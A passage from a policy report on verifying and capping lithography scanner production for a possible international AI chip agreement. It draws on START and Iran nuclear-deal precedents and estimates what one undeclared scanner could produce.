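A second treaty is a closer model for scanners. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited long-range missiles rather than banning them, so inspectors had to count the permitted ones. American monitors worked at Votkinsk under this treaty from January 1995. They could no longer take X-ray images, but they recorded a unique identifier on each SS-25 and SS-27 that left the plant, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from DTRA, the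 US defence agency that ran the mission. Inspectors who later found a missile without a registered number would have had reason to suspect secret production, and a register of scanners would work the same way.

### Iran's rotor tubes and bellows

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, known as the JCPOA, went further than the missile treaties because it covered the production of parts, including rotor tubes and bellows for centrifuges. A rotor tube is the thin-walled cylinder that spins inside a centrifuge. Bellows are thin, flexible rings that join several tubes in some centrifuges and let a long rotor spin without breaking. Few workshops can make either part because both need strong materials and precise work.

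Iran agreed to give the IAEA an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows and to report every change to it for 20 years. Inspectors could number and count the parts, including those inside finished centrifuges. Iran also had to declare the machines that shaped the parts, and the agency could monitor those machines continuously. Iran would have found it hard to make extra tubes unnoticed in a declared workshop.

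The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's extra monitoring, along with the Additional Protocol. The cameras kept running at first, but Iran withheld the recordings and said it would release them only if the sanctions ended.

This compromise soon broke down. In June 2021 an attack damaged a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts, and Iran removed the agency's cameras there. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, reached an understanding with Iran on September 12 about servicing the equipment. International Crisis Group quotes him telling the board that the agency's confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge "had been declining over time". The Jerusalem Post reported that by November he was complaining that Iran still refused access to Karaj.

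In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance equipment the agency had installed for the deal. The IAEA (2025) concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and would not be able to restore it.

Inspectors could still visit the main enrichment plants until June 2025, so their uranium figures remained much better than their centrifuge figures. The agency estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on June 13, 2025, when Israel began its attacks. But the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 2026) states that the agency cannot provide any information on Iran's current centrifuge inventory. The agency also cannot tell whether Iran has stopped making, assembling or testing centrifuges, because inspectors have had no access to the workshops since February 2021.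 An inspectorate for AI chips could similarly have good figures for wafers in declared fabs but not know how many scanners the country owned.

The attacks in June 2025, which the United States joined, ended much of the inspectors' remaining access. By late February 2026, inspectors had returned to every undamaged site except an unfinished power plant, but to none of the bombed ones, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28. Since then, inspectors are known to have visited only one nuclear site, the Bushehr power plant, in June and September.

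In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the agency is increasingly worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran told it about the day before the 2025 attacks began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. Without a count of Iran's centrifuges, the agency also has little basis for estimating how many might be there.

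### How a scanner compares

Like a missile, a scanner can be assembled at only a few plants and is too large to carry out unnoticed in one piece, which helps inspectors. But the SS-25 missile left Votkinsk fully assembled in its canister, so inspectors could ignore any vehicle below a certain size. Because a scanner leaves in many crates, the size limit at a scanner plant would have to be low enough to cover any vehicle that could carry a lens, and inspectors would have to open more vehicles.

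Like a centrifuge, a scanner has peaceful uses and depends on a few parts that are difficult to make. Scanners are much easier to count, however, because China relies on only a few hundred immersion scanners for advanced chips, while Iran had thousands of centrifuges. One person can carry a typical rotor tube, but a projection lens needs lifting equipment and careful transport. A workshop that can make such a lens is also likely to be harder to replace than one that makes rotor tubes.

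These differences favour combining the two precedents. Inspectors at the assembly plant's gate could register each lens and scanner, as START monitors registered missiles. Inspectors at the lens plant could keep an inventory like the one Iran accepted for rotor tubes. They would have little need for X-ray images, since scanners would be legal and the host state would have no reason to disguise one model as another unless the agreement treated the models differently.

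### Secrets, military work and scattered suppliers

Toolmakers would have good reason to fear for their trade secrets. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines data on 33 arms control treaties. The parties' own inspectors carried out inspections 95% of the time in bilateral treaties, while international institutions provided the inspectors about 47% of the time in multilateral treaties. The draft by Scher and colleagues would support independent verification by the United States and China. A Chinese toolmaker might therefore have to admit American inspectors, whose government has spent years trying to slow the company's progress. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their proposal.

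Americans have had similar fears. Before the Soviet inspectors arrived in Utah, Senator Orrin Hatch predicted that they would be trained intelligence agents and worried about nearby defence companies, according to the Deseret News.

Inspectors at a gate see crates and serial numbers, which reveal much less than the inside of a plant. Baker also points out that governments accepted comparable risks in nuclear arms control. Nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

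This is only partly reassuring for a lens maker. A rival gains little from knowing where the plant is but could gain a lot from watching how workers polish the glass. The inspectorate could point its cameras at the doors of the polishing rooms and at the store for finished lenses. That would protect more of the process, though inspectors could then miss lenses that left by another exit. A neutral institution would help too, but it might struggle to find staff. People who can recognise a scanner's parts have often worked for a toolmaker, and may want to do so again.

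Military work in the same plant is a more manageable problem. An optics institute may make lenses for satellites or weapons as well as scanners. Moscow let American inspectors live next to the Votkinsk plant even though it was assembling nuclear missiles, partly because the inspectors never went inside. A host state could move its scanner work into a separate building with its own fence. The move would be expensive, and for a lens plant it could take years because the equipment is very sensitive, so it would be best to plan it before production expands.

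It matters less that suppliers are scattered if inspectors concentrate on lenses and lasers. The host state could still set up a second, secret lens plant, but that would be much harder than renting another hall for assembly.

### When the host state withdraws consent

Monitoring at a toolmaker's plant cannot continue if the host state sends the inspectors home. Under a deal that took effect in January 2016, Iran agreed to 20 years of monitoring for its rotor tubes and bellows, but inspectors had full access for only about five years.

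An inspectorate can limit the damage from losing access to a plant by sending its records abroad every day. In Iran, the International Atomic Energy Agency lost even the recordings from when its cameras were still running, because they were kept in the country. With a daily count from a scanner plant, inspectors would know how many machines it had built by the day they left, and could work out the most it might have built since. If the plant could produce two scanners a month, a year without access would leave up to 24 unaccounted for. An agreement could let the other parties assume the full 24 until inspectors returned, which would give the host state a reason to let them back in.

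Threats of force make it harder to keep a country's consent to inspections. In February 2026 Grossi told Iran that its duty to cooperate could not depend on the removal of threats, but Iran continued to refuse. It has also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential. China could have similar concerns, because the draft by Scher and colleagues provides for disrupting dangerous AI development if necessary, and a detailed list of scanner and lens plants could look like a list of targets.

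Reciprocal access would give each side more to lose by withdrawing. Washington opened the Magna plant because Moscow was opening Votkinsk, and either side would have lost access to the other's plant if it had shut out inspectors. Beijing would probably ask to send inspectors to American toolmakers, and perhaps to Cymer's laser plant in San Diego. Washington could not grant access to ASML's assembly halls without Dutch consent.

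The parties could accept these measures in stages. Baker found that each of the strongest nuclear monitoring systems followed a weaker one, and that the United States and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Monitoring of scanner makers could likewise start with declarations and a few visits, and add permanent teams later. The first visits would be most useful soon, while China's toolmakers have delivered few enough immersion scanners for inspectors to check every one.

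## Limits on tool production and how many missing tools would matter

Inspectors can count scanners as they leave the plant, but they can't tell whether the host state has built too many unless the agreement sets a limit. One such limit is a production quota, which caps how many tools, or how much tool capacity, a state may build in a given period.

A production quota makes it easier to establish a violation once someone finds extra tools, but it doesn't help find them. If a host state builds 23 scanners under a quota of 20 and inspectors see only 20, the quota won't reveal the other three. Once they are found, the quota makes them a violation whatever their purpose. Without it, the host state could blame late paperwork or ordinary growth, and the other parties would have to argue about what the machines are for. Scher and colleagues defend numerical caps in treaties for a similar reason,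 since a number leaves less room for dispute than a description.

The agreement would still need a separate duty to declare every tool, because a state with a quota of 20 scanners could build 15, declare only 12, and hide three without exceeding the quota.

### Output, stock and capability

A limit on yearly output slows growth but doesn't stop it. A state that starts with 300 scanners, builds 20 a year and retires none will have 400 after five years. Negotiators would also have to decide whether a state can save unused quota. If it built only five scanners in the first year and carried over the other 15, it could build 35 in the second, which might look like preparation for leaving the agreement.

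A limit on total stock addresses that danger more directly, because it caps the number of machines a state would have when it left the agreement. Once the state reaches the limit, it can add a new scanner only by retiring an old one. Inspectors then have to confirm that the old machine is gone.

A capability limit restricts what each tool can do, for example by setting a maximum speed or a minimum error in aligning one layer with the next. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, recommends similar technical thresholds for export controls, which currently depend partly on which generation of chips the buyer says it will make. Fedasiuk and Torres report that SMIC has been testing an immersion scanner designed for 28 nm chips to make 7 nm ones. A treaty that exempted "28 nm tools" would have exempted that scanner.

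### The tool account

To check any of these limits, inspectors need an account of every tool over the year:

opening stock + built + imported = in use + stored + exported + scrapped

Suppose a state has 300 immersion scanners on January 1, then builds 20 and imports 10 during the year. It must account for 330 scanners. If inspectors find 306 in use and 11 in storage, and confirm that four were exported and eight were scrapped, they have accounted for 329. The missing scanner may have been in transit on December 31 or may be in a hidden fab.

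The account is hard to falsify because a false entry would have to agree with evidence held by several organisations. Inspectors at the assembly plant know how many scanners it built, foreign sellers and customs offices have records of imports, and fabs can show which machines are running.

Tools are easiest to hide in storage or among scrap. A buyer can leave a tool in a warehouse and later move it to any fab, as Patel and colleagues described, so inspectors should seal stored scanners. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a strict rule for scrapped AI chips that would also suit tools. A broken or surplus chip counts as working until the treaty's technical body certifies its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission.

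An account of scanners can balance even if some were never recorded. If a state hides ten scanners before the first inventory, they are missing from the opening stock and every later entry, so no discrepancy appears. The same is true of scanners built at an undeclared plant. The first inventory therefore deserves a great deal of effort, especially in China, where published estimates of the number of foreign scanners differ widely.

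### More capacity from the same machines

A fab can raise its output without adding a machine. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese fabs have spent the past two years getting more from their existing scanners with upgrades bought through secondary channels. The American Enterprise Institute report gives a speed of 275 to 330 wafers an hour for the class of ASML immersion scanner that China bought most in 2024. Upgrading 100 machines from the bottom of that range to the top would add as much capacity as 20 new scanners. That is a full year's quota in the example above, but the tool account would not change.

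Spare parts have a similar effect. A scanner that runs 60% of the time because it often breaks down could produce a quarter more if better parts let it run 75% of the time. Refurbishers can also return a machine to work after years in storage, or build a working scanner from parts of two retired ones. A rebuilt scanner should count as a new machine in the account unless inspectors can trace it to an old entry.

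Negotiators could instead limit the total number of exposures that a state's scanners can make in an hour. A quota of 20 scanners at 275 exposures an hour each would become 5,500 exposures an hour. Each scanner would count in proportion to its speed, and an upgrade that made one faster would use up more of the quota.

Exposures are harder to verify than machines, however. An inspector can read the number on a lens in a minute, but measuring a scanner's speed requires running test wafers and making sure that the operator hasn't slowed the machine down. A state could also exploit the capacity limit by building slower scanners and speeding them up after leaving the agreement. At 131 exposures an hour, the speed of ASML's 2007 model, the same quota would allow 41 scanners.

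Limiting both the number of scanners and their combined speed would be safer than limiting only one. Inspectors would count every machine, test the speed of a sample, and repeat the speed test after any major upgrade.

### What one unrecorded scanner could make

How much accuracy the count needs depends on how much harm a single missing machine could do. For an immersion scanner that makes nothing but AI chips,

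chips per year = (exposures per hour × 8,760 × share of time running ÷ immersion exposures per wafer) × usable chips per wafer.

8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The low case assumes a speed of 131 exposures an hour, because the AI Futures Project considers Yuliangsheng's prototype roughly equal to ASML's scanners of 2007. The high case assumes 330, the top speed in the American Enterprise Institute's range. In busy fabs, an immersion scanner typically completes 4,000 to 6,000 exposures a day, or about 60 to 90% of the maximum for a machine rated at 275 an hour.

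The number of exposures per wafer is less certain. A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and a fab without EUV must expose the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times. This suggests 24 to 48 immersion exposures, if older scanners print the other layers. James cites a comparison counting about 19 masks (the patterned plates) for multipatterning in the layers up to the second level of metal wiring. That fits the lower end of the range, since the chip has more layers above those.

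Huawei's Ascend 950, its main AI chip in 2026, is a suitable product for the example. A 2026 analysis of Huawei's chip production by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, describes the chip as two pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 400 mm² each. A 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 143 such dies, but many will have defects. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is

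yield = e^(−A × D),

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. James gives a defect density of about 0.14 for SMIC's 7 nm process, which means a yield of 57%, or 41 two-die chips per wafer. Epoch AI uses a more pessimistic example, in which 70% of small phone chips work. The same defect density would leave only 35% of the Ascend dies usable, enough for 25 chips.

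On paper, an Ascend 950 is about half as fast as NVIDIA's H100, so two of them make one H100-equivalent.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures per hour | 131 | 330 |
| Share of time running | 60% | 90% |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 48 | 24 |
| Finished wafers per year | 14,300 | 108,400 |
| Usable chips per wafer | 25 | 41 |
| Chips per year | 359,000 | 4.4 million |
| H100-equivalents per year | 179,000 | 2.2 million |

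Even in the low case, one slow scanner could expose enough wafers in a year for more than 11,000 clusters of 16 H100s. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of clusters above that size. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. If all of them were Ascend 950s, just over four scanners could do the immersion lithography in the low case, and one could do it in the high case.

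These results are consistent with China having hundreds of immersion scanners, because most of them make phone processors, memory and other ordinary chips. The wafer figures are also plausible, since the American Enterprise Institute report estimates that about 90 scanners could support several million 7 nm-class wafers, or tens of thousands per machine.

The high result is about 12 times the low one. Speed accounts for a factor of 2.5, exposures per wafer for 2, yield for about 1.6, and running time for about 1.5. On a declared scanner, a monitoring device could count exposures directly and reduce the uncertainty to a factor of about three, but inspectors would have no such count for a hidden machine.

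The conversion to H100s is probably generous too. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, reports that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found Huawei's previous chip, the Ascend 910C, to be 60% as good as an H100. Epoch AI's totals imply that it is about 79% as good on paper. If the Ascend 950 falls short of its on-paper performance by the same proportion, the range becomes roughly 136,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

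### What else the chips would need

The calculation assumes that the scanner can line up each exposure with the previous ones to within a few nanometres, as multipatterning requires. China's first domestic scanners probably can't do this well enough for 7 nm chips. They could still help by printing the easier layers of a chip, which would free a fab's foreign scanners for the difficult ones.

It also assumes the fab has matching process tools. Each scanner needs a track, an attached machine that coats and develops the resist. Tokyo Electron had 89% of the world market for tracks in 2022, according to James. The Chinese company Kingsemi has reached the 28 nm class. A hidden scanner would also need a good laser, suitable resist, and enough etching and deposition tools for multipatterning.

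Sources disagree about whether SMIC can make large AI chips at all. TechInsights examined a phone processor from SMIC's newest process and concluded in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that low yields would make the process unsuitable for data-centre chips. Epoch AI, however, expects Huawei to make hundreds of thousands of Ascend 950s on the same process in 2026. Huawei seems to have reduced the yield problem by using smaller dies than in the 910C. The yields in the table may still be higher than a new process would achieve, and they would be even less realistic for a secret fab with inexperienced staff.

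Memory is the tightest constraint. Epoch AI estimates that China will make enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026, fewer chips than a single scanner could produce in the low case. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, which makes them less useful for some kinds of AI work. A secret programme would have to divert memory from declared factories, smuggle it or accept weaker chips. Diversion would give inspectors a second chance to notice the programme, since the memory maker would have to explain where its products went.

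Finally, the dies and memory have to be packaged together, and some packages fail. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages worked for earlier Ascend chips. The same rate here would cut the totals in the table by a fifth.

The table therefore shows the most that a missing scanner could contribute if everything else were available. For the next few years, a single scanner is not much of a threat on its own, but it is a much more serious one when added to an existing supply of memory, process tools and packaging.

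### A 5% error over five years

Suppose the quota is 20 scanners a year and inspectors count exactly 20, but each year the plant builds one more that they miss. After five years there would be five undeclared scanners, even though a 5% error would be unremarkable in many kinds of industrial statistics.

If each scanner starts work the year after it is built, the first will have run for four years by the end of the fifth year, the second for three, and so on, for a total of ten scanner-years. In the low case, that is enough for 1.8 million H100-equivalents, about twice Huawei's estimated output for 2026. In the high case, it is enough for 22 million, close to Epoch AI's estimate of NVIDIA's entire 2026 output, but China would not have nearly enough memory for that many chips. From the sixth year, all five scanners would be running, and even in the low case they could add about 900,000 H100-equivalents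 a year.

The percentage error is misleading because the hidden scanners could all make AI chips, while most of the declared ones would do other work, so 5% of the scanners could produce far more than 5% of the AI chips. Scher and colleagues make the related argument that the risk from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, not only on their proportion of the total.

An inspectorate should state the acceptable error in its count as a number of machines. For immersion scanners, the target should be zero, and inspectors should follow up every discrepancy. For etching tools, an error of a few machines may be tolerable if the scanner count is reliable.

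### How many tools to check

The chance of finding an extra scanner depends on how many machines inspectors check. If they visit declared fabs, choose a share f of the scanners at random and compare each one with the register, the chance of finding at least one of d unregistered machines is about

1 − (1 − f)^d.

| Share of scanners checked | Chance of finding one extra scanner | Chance of finding at least one of five |
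|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Repeated checks help considerably. In the example with one extra scanner a year, inspectors who check a new random 20% at the end of each year have a 20% chance of discovering the scheme in the first year, a 74% chance by the end of the third, and a 96% chance by the end of the fifth. But by then the hidden machines may have been making chips for four years.

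Inspectors need two kinds of check, because a state might move a declared scanner to a secret site or install an undeclared one in an ordinary fab. They can discover that a declared scanner is missing by picking machines from the register and asking to see them, but to find an undeclared one, they have to start on the factory floor and check every machine there against the register.

All these figures assume that inspectors always recognise an irregular machine. If inspectors check half the scanners but notice a false serial number only 80% of the time, they have effectively checked 40%, and their chance of finding at least one of five irregular machines falls from 97% to 92%. The figures also assume that the extra machines are in declared fabs.

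With a few hundred immersion scanners to monitor, an inspectorate could check all of them each year rather than a sample. Sampling makes more sense for process tools, although detecting a large hidden production line takes far fewer checks than finding one stray machine. Inspectors would need to check only about 14% of all etching tools to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 20 undeclared ones, but 95% of them to have the same chance of finding a single undeclared tool.

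### Centrifuge limits in the Iran deal

The 2015 Iran deal combined all three kinds of limit. It limited stock by allowing Iran to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges for ten years. It limited capability by requiring those centrifuges to be IR-1s, Iran's oldest and least efficient model, though Iran could use a small number of better machines for research.

The deal also limited how Iran could replace broken centrifuges. Iran had thousands of surplus IR-1s, which it had to store under IAEA monitoring and use only as replacements. It could make new ones only if its stock of spares fell to 500 or below. Even then, it could build them no faster than its machines were failing, and the stock could not rise above 500.

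After eight years, Iran could begin making two advanced centrifuge models, the IR-6 and IR-8, up to 200 of each a year. For the first two years, it had to leave out the rotors. This schedule would have let Iran prepare its factories while delaying any increase in enrichment.

A scanner agreement could copy the replacement rule by letting a toolmaker build one new machine for each one that inspectors had seen destroyed. If the new scanner were faster, the owner might have to retire more than one old machine. Another option, based on the rule about rotors, would be to let a toolmaker assemble scanners above the quota but not install their projection lenses until the limit rose. That would be risky because the lenses might already exist elsewhere.

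Iran generally kept to the limits on enrichment until 2019, the year after the United States left the deal. The provisions on advanced centrifuges were due to start later, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. But the first three years show that a state can accept detailed limits on its own machines in return for something valuable, in this case relief from sanctions.

China would be in a much stronger position than Iran was, and would probably ask for equal treatment. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners in 2026 and plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027. Beijing is unlikely to accept a quota of 20 for Chinese toolmakers if the limit doesn't apply to ASML. A limit on each country's total stock of scanners might be easier to negotiate, since it would also cover the ones that American and allied fabs buy.

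Older arms control treaties offer some precedent for equal limits. START limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 warheads each. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the parties exchanged lists of their largest warships and limited both the number and tonnage of those ships. A scanner agreement could similarly limit both machines and exposures.

### Chip caps in AI proposals

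When current AI proposals limit production, they limit chips rather than tools. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared cap chip production. One is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, whose yearly cap is meant to let states replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses.

The cap on the number of chips is also meant to prevent a quick breakout, but it does not limit the capacity to make chips. A state could own 500 scanners, use them mainly for phone chips and stay within its limit on AI chips. If it then left the agreement, it could switch the scanners to AI chips as soon as it had enough memory and packaging. A cap on tools would address this more directly. Scher and colleagues also mention a ban on making any new AI chips as a simpler fallback if nobody can monitor production or stop smuggling. Inspectors would still have to confirm that fabs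 had shut down or were making only other products.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who want to pause the training of very powerful AI systems, make the other proposal in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They suggest that governments give each chipmaker a quota and require a licence for production above certain thresholds. Chipmakers would record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger, and inspectors would compare the ledger with factory output and shipping records. A company that broke the rules could lose access to lithography tools, although this threat would be much weaker against a chipmaker with a domestic supplier.

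Al Ramiah and colleagues use two existing systems as models. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs, based on how much it expects doctors and researchers to need. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, coordinates how much its members pump.

Neither OPEC's production quotas nor the DEA's have a very reassuring record. OPEC members have often exceeded theirs. The DEA has far more power over drug companies than any inspectorate would have over a government, yet it raised the quota for the opioid oxycodone by about 400% between 2002 and 2013, while overdose deaths were rising. Manufacturers could therefore comply fully with a limit that was much too high. The US Justice Department's inspector general later criticised the agency for reacting too slowly.

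Other authors treat a cap as something for inspectors to check or as a fallback. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists a maximum number of chips among the rules that fab inspections could verify, and Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors check that a fab has the manufacturing capacity it claims. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* discusses Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a slower transition to superintelligence. If consumer chip production seemed likely to roughly double, the AI Futures Project would consider a cap with tradable permits, or a redesign that made the chips useless for AI training.

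### Would a quota restrain anyone?

Critics could object that a quota legitimises the permitted machines. Opponents of the Iran deal complained that it accepted uranium enrichment in Iran, and a scanner quota would similarly accept that China may build some immersion scanners, which the United States has spent years trying to prevent. A government might also treat the ceiling as a target and subsidise its toolmakers until they reached it.

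The one-scanner calculation strengthens this objection. If about four slow scanners could expose enough wafers for all the AI chips Huawei plans to make in 2026, a quota of 20 a year would hardly limit AI production, and the several hundred scanners already in China matter more than any new ones. Negotiators who wanted to restrict AI chips would need a separate cap on the chips or on high-bandwidth memory, which is scarcer. But refusing to agree on a quota would not stop China from building scanners, and it would leave production with no limit at all. A quota would give that production legitimacy, but it would also set a limit that inspectors could check and oblige China to let them count the scanners.

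A quota also has no immediate effect if the host state doesn't want to build that many tools. Chinese companies may deliver about five immersion scanners in 2026, so a ceiling of 20 would not restrict them yet. It might in the 2030s if demand rises above 100 a year. An early agreement would therefore be easier to reach, since no company would have to cancel orders or scrap machines.

How tight the quota should be depends on the agreement's aim. In Plan A, computing power keeps growing while governments try to slow improvements in algorithms, the methods used to train AI. A quota on tools would then be fairly loose and would mainly help keep the account accurate. Staff at Lightcone helped produce the plan, but a Lightcone contributor to the AI Futures Project's online discussion of it preferred to restrict the supply of computing power heavily, estimating that this could often gain 15 to 30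 years. Under that approach, a tight limit on tools would be one of the most important parts of the agreement.

The most serious practical problem is that any fixed number becomes outdated. The fastest scanners now process about two and a half times as many wafers an hour as ASML's 2007 model, so a quota that counts only machines becomes looser with each new model. Capability limits can also fail when engineers find new uses for old equipment. SemiAnalysis notes that a fab could print even the finest metal lines of TSMC's 5 nm process without EUV.

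A limit on exposures would probably stay effective longer than a limit on machines or chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Huawei plans to make its chips four times as fast by 2028, but mostly by putting more silicon into each one, which requires more exposures. Computing power per exposure should therefore rise fairly slowly while China depends on immersion scanners.

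Progress in algorithms is much harder to offset. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to train an AI system to a given level has fallen threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a given number of chips could do training that takes 243 times as many today. No realistic quota could shrink that fast, which is one reason their draft also restricts research.

The parties could at least review the quota every year. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise limits on AI training, and point out that the European Commission can already update the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a vote of the full parliament. A similar panel could adjust the quota for faster scanners and better yields. But the host state would want some protection against sudden cuts, because a toolmaker has to order lenses and train workers years ahead.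 One compromise would be to fix the number of scanners for several years and let the panel change only the limit on their combined speed.

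## Finding tools built outside the declared plants

Registers, monitoring devices and quotas all depend on what the host state has declared. If the state built scanners in a hall it never reported, inspectors would need other evidence of the hall. China's recent scanner programmes are a rough test of how soon such evidence appears, because no foreign toolmaker had sales or service records for the finished machines.

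### Three Chinese programmes

Outsiders first learned of Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner on September 16, 2025, when the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing it (Stratfor, *China*, 2025). A week later, even the state-owned China Daily attributed the news to the Financial Times, which had relied on two anonymous sources (Ma, *SMIC trials homegrown lithography kit*, 2025). The public still does not know when the tests began, how many machines SMIC had, or which production steps it tried them on.

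Reuters revealed the EUV prototype on December 17, 2025, in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*. Two people familiar with the project said that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished the machine early that year. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, and the wider effort involves thousands of engineers. In April 2025, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had said China would need "many, many years" to develop such technology. He may still be right about a commercial machine, but the prototype probably already existed when he said this, and ASML gave no public sign of knowing about it. Six months after the Reuters report, the AI Futures Project still could not tell how the prototype was related to Yuliangsheng or its parent company, SiCarrier.

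The third disclosure came on July 27, 2026, when The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* cited two people who said that a state-backed company in Shanghai, which it did not name, was making immersion scanners. The next day, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, citing a single source. Two state-owned shareholders had set up Aishengna in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion. It had no website and had taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng.

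Sources then disagreed about how many machines existed. The Information's sources expected about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first deliveries later in 2026. On July 30, *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five. In October, however, Chiu wrote that leading chipmakers might receive a machine before the end of the year. After three months, outsiders had not settled whether any of the machines had reached a fab, even though the machines were large and there were only a handful of them.

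| Programme | Earlier event | First public report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner | SMIC began testing on an unknown date | September 16, 2025 | Unknown |
| EUV prototype | Completed in early 2025 | December 17, 2025 | Roughly 9 to 11 months |
| Aishengna's immersion scanners | Company set up in August 2023; production began on an unknown date | July 27, 2026; company named on July 28 | Almost three years from the company's founding; unknown from the start of production |

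A ten-month delay would matter for a production line, because Aishengna could build about 17 scanners in that time at the rate of 20 a year planned for 2027.

The real delays may be much longer, because the table includes only programmes that somebody reported. If another Chinese team has secretly built a scanner, its delay is still growing and is missing from the table. The three disclosures therefore cannot show what share of secret programmes become known.

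The teams were also hiding from competitors and from officials who enforce export controls. A state breaking a treaty would probably be more careful, and might not send its first machines to well-known chipmakers. But intelligence agencies may have known about these programmes long before reporters did, and inspectors would have rights of access that reporters lack. The chronology is therefore better evidence of what journalists can find than of what inspectors would miss.

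### Rumours and false alarms

Inspectors would also have to deal with reports of machines that do not exist. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that Chinese companies, universities and local governments compete for Beijing's attention and money, so they have good reason to exaggerate. Claims that China could make 5 nm chips with its own tools circulated for years and proved false.

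In March 2025, Chinese media reported claims that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year. According to Tom's Hardware, no primary source ever confirmed them. But the Shenzhen team finished its prototype at about the same time. Inspectors who dismissed the rumour would have been right about trial production but would have missed the prototype.

Official records can mislead too. In December 2025, China's science ministry announced a contract for an SMEE scanner with the model number SSC800/10. The "800" led to speculation that this was SMEE's long-awaited 28 nm machine, the SSA800. Later reporting suggested the scanner was an older type that uses 248 nm light, according to the AI Futures Project.

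An agreement would need an easy way to settle such questions, for example a duty to answer written queries within a few days. If every rumour required a surprise visit, the host state would soon lose patience. But a treaty might also reduce the number of exaggerated claims, because a state with an illegal production line would have no reason to boast about it.

### Traces that fade as suppliers become Chinese

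Foreign parts, such as those in the EUV prototype, are among the best traces today of tools built outside the declared plants. Most of Aishengna's components are Chinese, but some critical ones still come from Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (van Gerven, 2025) reported that Yuliangsheng's scanner also had some foreign parts.

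If foreign suppliers reported their sales of scanner parts, inspectors could compare them with the number of declared scanners. Suppose a declared plant builds 20 scanners in a year, each needing one unit of a certain part, but the country imports 26 units. The other six should be in stock, in use as replacements or in scrap. If they are not, a second plant may have received them.

Second-hand parts are harder to trace. International banks regularly auction used chipmaking equipment, and Reuters found older ASML lithography machines listed on a Chinese auction site as recently as October 2025. Canon said it was not aware of the reports that the prototype contained its parts. An agreement could require sellers of used scanners to register every sale, including sales for scrap. But both kinds of evidence disappear when Chinese companies can make every critical part, and a state could stockpile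 foreign parts before then.

Imported photoresist is evidence that someone is using a scanner, rather than building one. James also reports that Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the resist that immersion scanners use. Almost any fab in China therefore depends on foreign chemical companies for it. Resist also spoils, usually within months to about a year, so a large stockpile of it is less useful than a stockpile of lenses.

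A single scanner needs very little resist, which limits the usefulness of this trace. If coating a wafer takes 2 millilitres (an illustrative figure), a slow hidden scanner that made about 690,000 exposures a year would use about 1,400 litres. If China had 300 immersion scanners making 5,000 exposures a day each, they would use about 1.1 million litres a year. The hidden scanner would add roughly 0.1% to that total, an increase that ordinary waste and changes in stock could easily conceal. Import figures could reveal a large hidden fab, but probably not one extra scanner.

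A large order for EUV resist would be a clearer warning. China has no commercial EUV scanners, so it should need only small amounts for research, and its companies have barely begun to develop their own resist. Like the evidence from foreign parts, this warning would disappear if Chinese chemical companies caught up.

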